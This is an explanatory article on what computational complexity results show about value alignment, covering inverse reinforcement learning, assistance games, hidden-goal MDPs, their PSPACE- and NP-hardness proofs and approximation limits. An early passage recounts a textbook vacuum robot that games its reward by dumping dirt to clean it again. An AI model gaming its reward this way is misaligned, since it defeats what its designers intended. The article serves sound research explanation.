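# What computational complexity results show about the difficulty of value alignment

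## Value alignment as a computational problem

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what the people it serves want or value. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, whatever method is used to solve it. Researchers have written several versions of the alignment problem as exact mathematical tasks and proved how much of these resources those tasks require.

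Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that anyone building a machine that is hard to interfere with should first make certain that its built-in goal is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Wiener and adds an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again until its battery runs out.

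### A cook, a robot and an unknown dish

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model for a sequence of choices, such as those a kitchen robot makes while helping a cook prepare dinner. It has states (what is in the pan, which vegetables are chopped), actions (fetch, chop, heat, wait) and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. For example, heating the water for a minute might bring it to the boil with probability 0.8. It also has a reward function, which defines success by assigning a number to each state or action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy yields the most reward on average over time.

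In an MDP, the decision-maker can see the state. If the robot can see the kitchen and knows that the cook wants curry, an MDP describes its situation. If the cook wants either curry or soup and has not said which, the robot faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees only clues about the state and must act on beliefs, meaning probabilities for what the state might be.

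Suppose the robot initially assigns curry and soup a probability of 50% each. The cook then takes down the rice, which she does on 90% of curry evenings and 30% of soup evenings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of curry rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Fetching the right ingredient earns 1 point and fetching the wrong one loses 1, so fetching coconut milk now is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. Asking annoys the cook, which subtracts 0.2, but it guarantees the right ingredient, for a total of 0.8, so the robot should ask. Acting without asking is better only when the probability of one dish exceeds 90%.

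This calculation is easy with two dishes and one clue, but it gets harder over many steps. If any of ten clues can arrive at each step, there are ten billion possible histories after ten steps, and a policy may need a different answer for each.

### Five formulations

Researchers have turned value alignment into at least five kinds of mathematical problem.

- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The robot watches the cook for a month and estimates what she likes.
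- An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a cooperative game in which person and robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The cook may slow down to show the robot where the spices are, because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.
- Reward design means choosing a reward function so that an agent that optimizes it behaves as wanted. The vacuum robot's designer failed at it.
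- Preference elicitation means learning what someone prefers by asking questions. The aim is to find a good dish before the cook runs out of patience.
- Planning under moral rules starts from rules, or a moral theory, that people have already settled on, and looks for a plan that complies. The robot must get dinner on the table without ever leaving a hot pan within a toddler's reach.

These tasks have different inputs and outputs. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour and returns a reward function, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do with that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns a person wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. An algorithm for an assistance game takes a full model of the situation, including every goal the person might have, and returns a policy for each player. A proof that one formulation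 is hard therefore doesn't apply to another unless someone shows how to translate between them.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theorists count the steps an algorithm takes as a function of the input length, n. They call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have a fast algorithm.

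NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding a "clique" of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who has such a group can prove it by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast method for finding them.

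A reduction translates one problem into another, which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. For example, suppose the kitchen robot is planning a buffet. It knows which dishes each guest will eat, and it wants the smallest menu that has something for every guest. We can use this problem to find out whether a network of 1,000 people contains a clique of 300, meaning 300 people who are all friends with each other. We create one dish per person and, for every pair who are not friends, one guest who eats only those two people's dishes. If some menu of 700 dishes feeds everybody, the 300 people whose dishes are left out must all be friends, because any two who were not would leave a guest with nothing to eat. Conversely, if 300 people are all friends, the other 700 dishes feed everybody. A fast method for planning buffets would therefore also let us find cliques quickly.

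Every problem in NP reduces to the clique problem in polynomial time, and therefore also to the buffet problem, because the clique problem translates into it. The buffet problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is NP-complete. Translating the buffet problem into the clique problem instead would show only that the buffet problem is no harder than the clique problem.

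Four further categories come up in work on alignment. Problems in coNP have short proofs for their "no" answers. One example is whether a robot never serves peanuts to an allergic guest, since a single case in which it does proves that the answer is no. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Planning under uncertainty is often of this kind. The problem is whether there is an action such that, whatever clue comes next, there is another suitable action, and so on, and a computer can explore these branches one at a time and reuse its memory. In NEXP, even the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long. A typical case is a team whose members see different things and cannot communicate, so that their joint plan is a huge table of responses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that general problems of this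 type are NEXP-complete, though assistance games have a structure that makes them easier. Undecidable problems have no algorithm that gives the right answer on every input. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops.

| Class | What its problems share | What a hardness result must assume to rule out a fast general algorithm |
|---|---|---|
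| NP | A "yes" has a quickly checkable proof | P ≠ NP, unproved |
| coNP | A "no" has a quickly checkable proof | P ≠ NP, unproved |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough | P ≠ PSPACE, unproved, though it would follow from P ≠ NP |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that takes up to exponential time to check | Nothing; this is a theorem |
| Undecidable problems | No algorithm is right on every input | Nothing; this is a theorem |

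NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm gives the right answer on every input in polynomial time. This concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, and the invented guests in the buffet reduction do not look much like those at a real party. How far worst-case proofs bear on real AI systems is disputed. NP-hardness also does not rule out good approximate answers. If the menu can hold only k dishes, repeatedly adding the dish that feeds the most guests who are still hungry always feeds at least 63% as many guests as the best possible menu of k dishes. That guaranteed fraction of the best value is the method's approximation factor. Finally, NP-hardness is only a lower bound on difficulty, and even the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, is NP-hard.

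### P versus NP in December 2026

Whether P equals NP is still an open question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. But there were many related developments in the autumn of 2026, and some of them affect how to interpret hardness results.

The most important change is that the exponential time hypothesis is now known to be false. Proposed in 1999, it held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of constraints can all hold at once, where each constraint requires at least one of three yes/no conditions to hold. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that beats the bound, with computer-checked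 proofs. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm, published in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n.

So an NP-hardness proof no longer suggests that the time needed is fully exponential, and any lower bound that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has lost its premise. Proofs that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. Nothing has changed yet for practical computing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

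In November the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a quantity defined from a table of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. This does not settle P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% following the October result and raising it again following this one.

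Experts disagree about how soon a proof might come. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". On 3 December, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he didn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compared using language models on the problem to having cavemen work on a moon landing. Given how the autumn went, his confidence about the timing looks hard to justify. But he seems right, whatever happens, that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

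NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results for alignment rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and limits on approximation stated with "unless P = NP" depend on the same assumption. PSPACE-hardness results need only the weaker assumption in the table.

### Time, data and questions

Computing time is one of three resources that an alignment method can run short of. Another is data. The sample complexity of a task is the number of observations it needs, however much computing power is available. To tell whether the cook makes curry on 50% or 55% of evenings, with a 5% chance of error either way, the robot must watch about a thousand dinners. Halving the gap between the two rates would roughly quadruple that number.

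Questions and messages are the remaining resource. Query complexity counts the questions asked. If the cook has one of 1,000 dishes in mind, the robot may need ten yes/no questions to identify it, since nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Communication complexity counts the bits exchanged. Two hosts who each hold a list of 30 yes/no preferences must exchange at least 30 bits in the worst case to be certain whether their lists match.

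A problem can require a lot of computing but few samples, queries or messages, or the reverse. In the buffet problem, the robot already knows every guest's tastes and has nothing left to ask, but the problem is still NP-hard. Guessing one dish out of 1,000 takes almost no computing, but no computer can do it reliably with nine yes-or-no questions. Lower bounds on samples, queries and messages therefore hold whether or not P = NP.

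### Listed states and short descriptions

"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the length of the input, so whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time can depend on how the input is written. Well-known algorithms find an optimal policy for an MDP in time polynomial in the number of states. For the kitchen robot, that number doubles with each yes/no feature used to describe the kitchen (is the hob on, is the onion chopped, is the rice washed), so 30 features give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, states.

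An engineer would write the 30 features and a page of rules, such as "turning on the hob heats the pan", rather than list a billion states. This is a succinct description, and it is exponentially shorter than the full list. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description the engineer supplies. A computer that handles a million states per second makes one pass over the 30-feature kitchen in 18 minutes. With 60 features, one pass takes about 36,000 years.

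Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game can be converted into a single-agent POMDP in which the number of hidden states equals the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible goals. This growth is modest by the standards of the field, but a kitchen with 30 binary features and 1,000 possible dishes still produces more than a trillion hidden states.

The same ambiguity can make a problem look harder than it is. A hardness proof for succinct descriptions covers every set of rules of a given length, including contrived ones in which each feature affects all the others. In a real kitchen, washing the rice doesn't affect the hob, and an algorithm may be able to exploit this independence.

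### Complexity of value

In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system built to do the right thing without further input from humans would need a large amount of information in its goals. The name of this well-known AI safety thesis is easily confused with computational complexity, but the thesis concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

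Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Few of these reduce to one another. The thesis is that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle generates those facts, and that values are fragile. A system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing part were the requirement that someone be conscious of living the good life.

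The middle claim rests partly on a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so almost no long string has a short description. The argument seems weak to the extent that human values are not a string drawn at random, and Yudkowsky grants that there is no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail.

A goal can have a short description and still require enormous computing time, or the reverse. Yudkowsky allows that a very small program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared, but this would take a hopeless amount of computation. The goal "feed every guest with the fewest dishes" fits on one line but is NP-hard. A table of ratings for a million dishes is long, but looking up an entry takes almost no time.

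The thesis does connect with complexity results on how much data and how many questions a system needs to learn someone's values. If a full account of those values takes 1,000 incompressible bytes, a system that starts with no information about them and learns only from yes/no answers needs about 8,000 answers to learn the full account. The information can also come from other sources, such as observed behaviour or the enormous amount people have already written about what they care about.

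## Exact proofs: helping a person whose goal is hidden

Complexity theorists studied planning with hidden information long before anyone used it as a model of alignment. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Like most such results, theirs concerns a yes/no question, in this case whether some policy earns at least a given target on average. Part of the difficulty comes from the size of the policies. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem drops to a class between NP and PSPACE if policies must have short descriptions.

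Planning is much harder for a team whose members see different things. The usual model is the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent has its own observations and actions but all share one reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for even two such agents is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

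Their reduction starts from a tiling puzzle in which only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other on a square board. A board with 2²⁰ squares on each side has more than a trillion squares, but its side length can be written in only 21 binary digits. In the two-agent version, each agent receives a random square and must name a tile for it without hearing from the other. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares. To be sure of avoiding this, they must have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole board, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. A model that kept track of both squares would be exponentially large, so the process stores only one digit of each square's position. The agents must then repeat their positions digit by digit, without knowing which digit will be checked.

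With no limit on the number of steps, even a single agent's problem can be undecidable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy in a POMDP reaches a given target. The problem remains undecidable with discounting, in which each reward counts for less the later it arrives, but discounting makes approximation possible. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rewards after step 100 add up to less than 0.0003 times the largest possible reward for one step, so a planner can ignore them and still be almost exactly right.

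### A hidden goal

An assistant that helps one person seems to have a much easier task. The kitchen robot can see the kitchen and everything the cook does, and only her goal is hidden. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this a hidden-goal MDP. It consists of:

- a set S of world states and a finite set G of possible goals
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant, which can usually also choose to do nothing
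- transition probabilities and rewards, both of which may depend on the goal
- the person's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal
- the probabilities of the possible starting states and goals.

The goal is chosen at random at the start and never changes. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant tries to earn as much reward as it can for her. It knows the whole model, including how she behaves for each goal. If it also knew her goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. We can therefore think of a hidden-goal MDP as a collection of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal, where the assistant doesn't know which one it is in.

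Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is still PSPACE-complete under this restriction, although they had expected it to help. This holds even if every action has a completely predictable effect, a condition that makes general POMDPs only NP-complete. The problem remains this hard because the person's own behaviour can still be random.

### The proof, with a window and a fan

The proof is a reduction from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has a series of yes/no variables, introduced alternately by "for all" and "there is", followed by a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause holds if at least one of its conditions does. Fern and colleagues turn the formula into an assistance problem as follows.

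1. Each clause becomes a possible goal, and the person secretly picks one of them at random.
2. The person sets the "for all" variables by tossing a fair coin, whatever her goal is.
3. The assistant sets the "there is" variables.
4. When every variable has a value, the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose x₁ means that the window is open and x₂ means that the fan is on. The cook tosses a coin to decide about the window, and then the robot decides about the fan. Take the formula

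for all x₁ there is x₂: (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

The cook wants either some moving air or no draught from having the window open and the fan on together. The robot can look at the window, then turn the fan on if the window is closed and off if it is open. This satisfies both clauses every time, so the formula is true and the robot's value is 1.

Now change the second clause:

for all x₁ there is x₂: (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂).

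If the window is open, both clauses hold. If it is shut, one possible goal requires the fan to be on and the other requires it to be off, so the robot can only guess. The robot earns 1 in half of the cases and an average of 1/2 in the other half, so its value is 3/4, and the formula is false.

The same reasoning works for formulas of any length. If the formula is true, the assistant can respond to any sequence of tosses in a way that makes all the clauses hold, so it always earns 1. If the formula is false, every policy leaves some clause unsatisfied for some sequence of tosses, so the average is below 1. An algorithm that could tell whether the assistant's value reaches 1 could therefore decide whether the formula is true.

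To keep the model small, the state contains only the number of the next variable and whether the secret clause holds yet. The assistant can see the state, but this doesn't help it, because once the clause holds, its remaining choices don't matter, and until then it should be working on the unsatisfied clauses anyway.

The values that the assistant must tell apart can be extremely close. Suppose there are 100 clauses and 40 variables, 20 of which the person sets by tossing a coin. If just one sequence of tosses leaves just one clause unsatisfied, the assistant's value is 1 − 1/(100 × 2²⁰), or about 0.99999999. The proof shows that it is hard to distinguish this value from 1, but not that it is hard to do nearly as well as possible. For several kinds of POMDP, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows separately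 that efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee near-optimal policies.

Fern and colleagues themselves call the instances in their proof "quite pathological", mainly because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. This seems right, since people's actions usually give some clue to their goals. A cook who wants the window open doesn't normally decide what to do by tossing a coin, and one who wants curry tends to take down the rice.

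### A competent cook and harmless help

The same paper introduces a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, which rules out three possibilities that the general hidden-goal MDP allows: the person may act so badly on her own that her actions give no evidence about her goal, she may ignore useful help, and the assistant may make things worse.

In a helper-action MDP, the assistant has a helper action corresponding to each action the person might take, such as holding out a pan she might reach for. For each state and goal, she considers a certain set of actions acceptable. If the assistant's offer matches one of these, she takes it and the assistant earns 1 point. If it doesn't, she ignores the offer and does something acceptable instead, and the assistant loses no points.

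Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete. Fern and colleagues reuse their earlier proof but let random events in the environment set the "for all" variables. The person accepts every suggestion until the last one, which she accepts only if the secret clause holds. With 20 "there is" variables, any assistant is guaranteed at least 19 of 20 points, even if it chooses blindly, so the only hard part is determining whether it can guarantee the twentieth.

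A simple rule can therefore do well. It keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything so far, weighted by their initial probabilities, and offers the action that is acceptable under goals with the largest total weight. It looks only one step ahead. Fern and colleagues measure an assistant by its regret, which here is the number of points it loses compared with an assistant that knew the goal from the start. The informed assistant would have every offer accepted, so regret equals the number of rejected offers.

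For example, suppose the possible dishes are curry (40%), soup (35%) and risotto (25%). Rice suits curry and risotto (65% together), while the stock pot suits soup and risotto (60%), so the robot offers the rice. If the cook refuses it and takes down the stock pot, soup is the only possible dish left.

Every rejected offer at least halves the total weight of the remaining goals. A rejection rules out every goal that the offer suited, because the cook would have accepted, and every goal that her own action doesn't suit. If the goals that the offer suited held at least half the weight, at most half remains. If they held less than half, the goals that her own action suits also held less than half, because the robot had offered the most widely acceptable action. Only those goals can remain, so less than half the weight is left.

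W starts at 1, so after n mistakes it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal never leaves the list, so its initial probability p is also at most 1/2ⁿ, which gives n ≤ log₂(1/p). Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the sum of p·log₂(1/p). This sum is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

With 1,024 equally likely dishes, the robot makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the dinner takes. If the dinner has 100 steps, it earns at least 90 of the 100 possible points. If the cook makes curry half the time and the other 1,023 dishes equally often the rest of the time, the robot averages at most about 6 mistakes, and at most one on curry evenings. A robot that doesn't know how often the cook makes each dish can treat all 1,024 as equally likely and still make at most 10 mistakes.

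No assistant can do much better than this in general. Fern and colleagues describe a binary tree of choices with one goal at the end of each branch, in which every offer has a 50% chance of being wrong. With 1,024 goals, any assistant makes at least 5 mistakes on average. Fern and colleagues did not determine where between 5 and 10 the true limit lies.

The guarantee holds only if the person is competent and consistent, the true goal is on the robot's list, and wrong help is harmless. If the cook wants curry but waves the rice away because she would rather fetch it herself, the robot wrongly rules out curry for good. If each wrong offer subtracted c points and changed nothing else, the same argument would limit the loss to 10(1 + c) points. There is no such limit for a robot that might put peanuts in an allergic guest's dinner. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal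 MDPs in general.

A robot that makes few mistakes may still need a lot of computing. If the cook's goal is a combination of 60 yes/no preferences, the robot makes at most 60 mistakes, but it may have to add up the weights of 2⁶⁰ possible goals to choose each offer.

### Where exact answers are easy

Fern and colleagues also found special cases of helper-action MDPs that are easier to solve exactly. The table measures difficulty in terms of full lists of states and goals.

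| Acceptable actions for each state and goal | Environment | What the assistant optimizes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Random or predictable | Average reward | The one-step rule is optimal |
| One | Predictable | Worst-case regret | Polynomial time |
| Up to a fixed number k | Predictable | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Any number | Random | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |

If the cook has only one acceptable action, she takes it whatever the robot suggests. The suggestion can't affect how the dinner proceeds or what the robot learns, so the robot has no reason to plan beyond the next step. If she is equally happy to chop the onion or heat the pan, she does whichever the robot suggests, so its suggestions can lead to situations where her goal is harder to infer. This makes the robot's problem NP-complete. In the proof, the robot's suggestions set the variables of a 3-SAT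 problem, and the robot can avoid all mistakes only if that 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The polynomial-time method draws the person's possible routes to her goals as a tree and calculates the tree's rank, which equals the smallest achievable worst-case regret. The end of a branch has rank 0. Any other point has the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more of them tie for the highest. A tree that splits evenly in two at every fork until it reaches 1,024 goals has rank 10. If only one goal splits off at each fork, the rank is 1 even with 1,024 goals, because the robot can always assume she will stay on the main route, and its first mistake reveals her goal.

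### Trials with people

Fern and colleagues tested assistants of this type on 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State University. The assistants estimated the probability of each goal from the user's actions. For each goal, they then calculated how good each possible action would be if they knew that goal was the right one, and averaged the results over the goals. This method ignores the value of learning more about the goal.

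In the first game, users crossed a 7-by-7 grid to fetch an object and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 51% and 55%, compared with the fewest possible without help. Opening doors at random would cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would cut it by 78%.

In the second game, users cooked one of eight recipes, and the two versions saved 54% and 64%. Users couldn't ignore the assistant, so the game falls outside the guarantee for helper-action MDPs. The researchers did not allow the assistant to pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

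The slower alternative is to look several moves ahead. With simulated users, this raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62% but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made no significant difference.

A third test used 810 real requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders, again with simulated users. The assistant suggested three folders at a time and revised its suggestions after each click. Users needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with an existing prediction tool and 2.6 with the Windows default.

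These trials support the objection that the hard instances are unrepresentative, at least for goals that people's actions quickly reveal. But the trials are small, and in both games the system told each user which goal to pursue and the assistant knew all the possible goals in advance. They are weak evidence about people who are unsure what they want or whose goals are not among those the assistant knows.

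### Assistance games

A hidden-goal MDP treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. In an assistance game she is a second decision-maker, who can change her behaviour to inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by:

- a set S of world states
- a set A_H of actions for the human and a set A_R for the robot
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for the next state s′
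- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- probabilities P₀(s, θ) for the starting state and the parameter
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state and choose actions at the same time. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ.

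An example from the paper shows why it matters that the human can adapt. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ each and staples 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone acting alone would have no reason to do so unless θ was exactly 0.5.

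An assistance game is a kind of Dec-POMDP, so in principle it could be as hard as the tiling problem. But the human's only private information is θ, which she learns once, at the start. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table listing one action for each possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her θ, which gives the coordinator evidence about θ.

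The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (s, θ), where |S| is the size of S. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include each agent's history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an assistance game, an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

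The coordinator's problem is still large, because it chooses among whole decision rules. There are |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules, and each can be paired with any of the |A_R| robot actions. If both players have 5 actions and there are 10 possible rewards, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ × 5 = 48,828,125 options at every step. An eleventh possible reward raises this to 244,140,625. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later removed the exponential factor by calculating the human's best response directly, which leaves only the robot's 5 actions to choose from.

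The reduction gives an upper limit on the difficulty. For a game with a limited number of steps, the problem is in PSPACE, because a computer can try the decision rules one at a time and reuse its memory. This does not show that assistance games are PSPACE-hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that hidden-goal MDPs can be considered a special case of assistance games, but the hardness proof for hidden-goal MDPs does not carry over, because it relies on the person tossing coins. In the second window-and-fan formula, a cook who shared the robot's reward and could choose for herself would open the window, raising the value from 3/4 to 1.

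Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that in a repeated version of these games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint reward, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

A real cook and robot also have to settle on the same plan, a practical problem that doesn't arise with a single coordinator. Setting out the bread first could mean curry and setting out the onions first could mean soup, or the other way round, and both conventions may be equally good. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the general point that treating players with a shared reward as one planner preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues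 accept that programming both players to follow a coordinated policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the solutions could help train people to be better teachers.

The reduction also requires both players to see the whole state. If the cook can't see into the fridge and the robot can't see the hob, each has private observations throughout the evening. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that such games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard again. This model is probably more realistic for assistants that work with people in large organizations or on long projects.

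Very short interactions are easier even with private observations. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI assistant that can act at once or first let a person decide whether to switch it off. The person and the assistant may have seen different things. Deciding whether some pair of policies reaches a given payoff in this game is NP-complete. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The payoff problem is in NP because each policy is a list of responses to single observations, so a computer can check a proposed pair by going through every combination of what the person and the assistant might have seen.

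## Limits on approximation: how good can an efficient assistant be?

The PSPACE-hardness proof for hidden goals depends on distinguishing values as close as 1 and 0.99999999, a difference too small to matter in practice. A stronger result would show that even a rough approximation is hard to compute, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented one for assistance games at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They proved that efficient algorithms can guarantee at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, and designed efficient algorithms that reach this limit.

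### The repeated game

In the assistance games of the previous section, the person has one goal throughout. Here the person and the assistant play T short rounds, and her preference can change from one round to the next. Each round goes as follows.

1. The person sees her current preference θ, one of N possibilities, and takes one of M_H actions.
2. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds with one of M_A actions.
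3. Both receive the same reward r(a_H, a_A; θ), which lies between 0 and 1.

The preferences can follow any sequence that the players' actions don't affect. The assistant finds out only what its own response earned. The person knows θ, so she can also work out what other responses would have earned.

Suppose a cook makes one of six dishes each evening, all equally often. Her hands are full, so she can signal her robot only by knocking on the counter once or twice, and the robot then brings one of three trays. Tray A suits dishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, tray B suits dishes 1, 2 and 5, and tray C suits dishes 3, 4 and 6. A suitable tray earns 1 and an unsuitable one earns 0.

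A policy for the cook, π_H, assigns one of 2 signals to each of the 6 dishes, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies. A policy for the robot, π_A, assigns one of 3 trays to each signal, so there are 3² = 9. This gives 64 × 9 = 576 joint policies. With N dishes, M_H signals and M_A trays, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) joint policies. This number grows very quickly. With 20 dishes, 5 signals and 10 trays, it is about 10¹⁹.

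| Trays the robot uses | Dishes it can serve | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/6 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5/6 |
| B and C | All six | 1 |

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. Write rₜ(π_H, π_A) for the reward in round t if the players follow those policies, and π_H⁽ᵗ⁾ and π_A⁽ᵗ⁾ for the policies they actually use in that round. For a target fraction α between 0 and 1, the regret is

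R = α · max Σₜ rₜ(π_H, π_A) − Σₜ rₜ(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾),

where the maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies. The first term is a fraction α of what the best fixed pair would have earned, judged with hindsight. The second is what the players did earn.

Over 600 evenings with 100 of each dish, the best pair earns 600. A cook and robot who made the best use of trays A and B would earn 500. Their regret is 100 if α = 1, but −121 if α = 0.632, because the target is then 379. A learning method succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, since the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

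### The reduction from maximum coverage

The maximum coverage problem is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. The buffet with room for only k dishes and the robot's choice of trays, where k = 2, are both examples. A greedy method always takes the set with the most new elements. In the robot's case, it takes tray A first, and its second tray can add only one new dish. It serves five dishes, although trays B and C together would serve all six.

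Any coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game. Each element becomes a possible preference, each set becomes an assistant action, and the person gets k actions that serve only as signals. All preferences are equally likely. The players earn 1 if the assistant's set contains the person's element and 0 otherwise.

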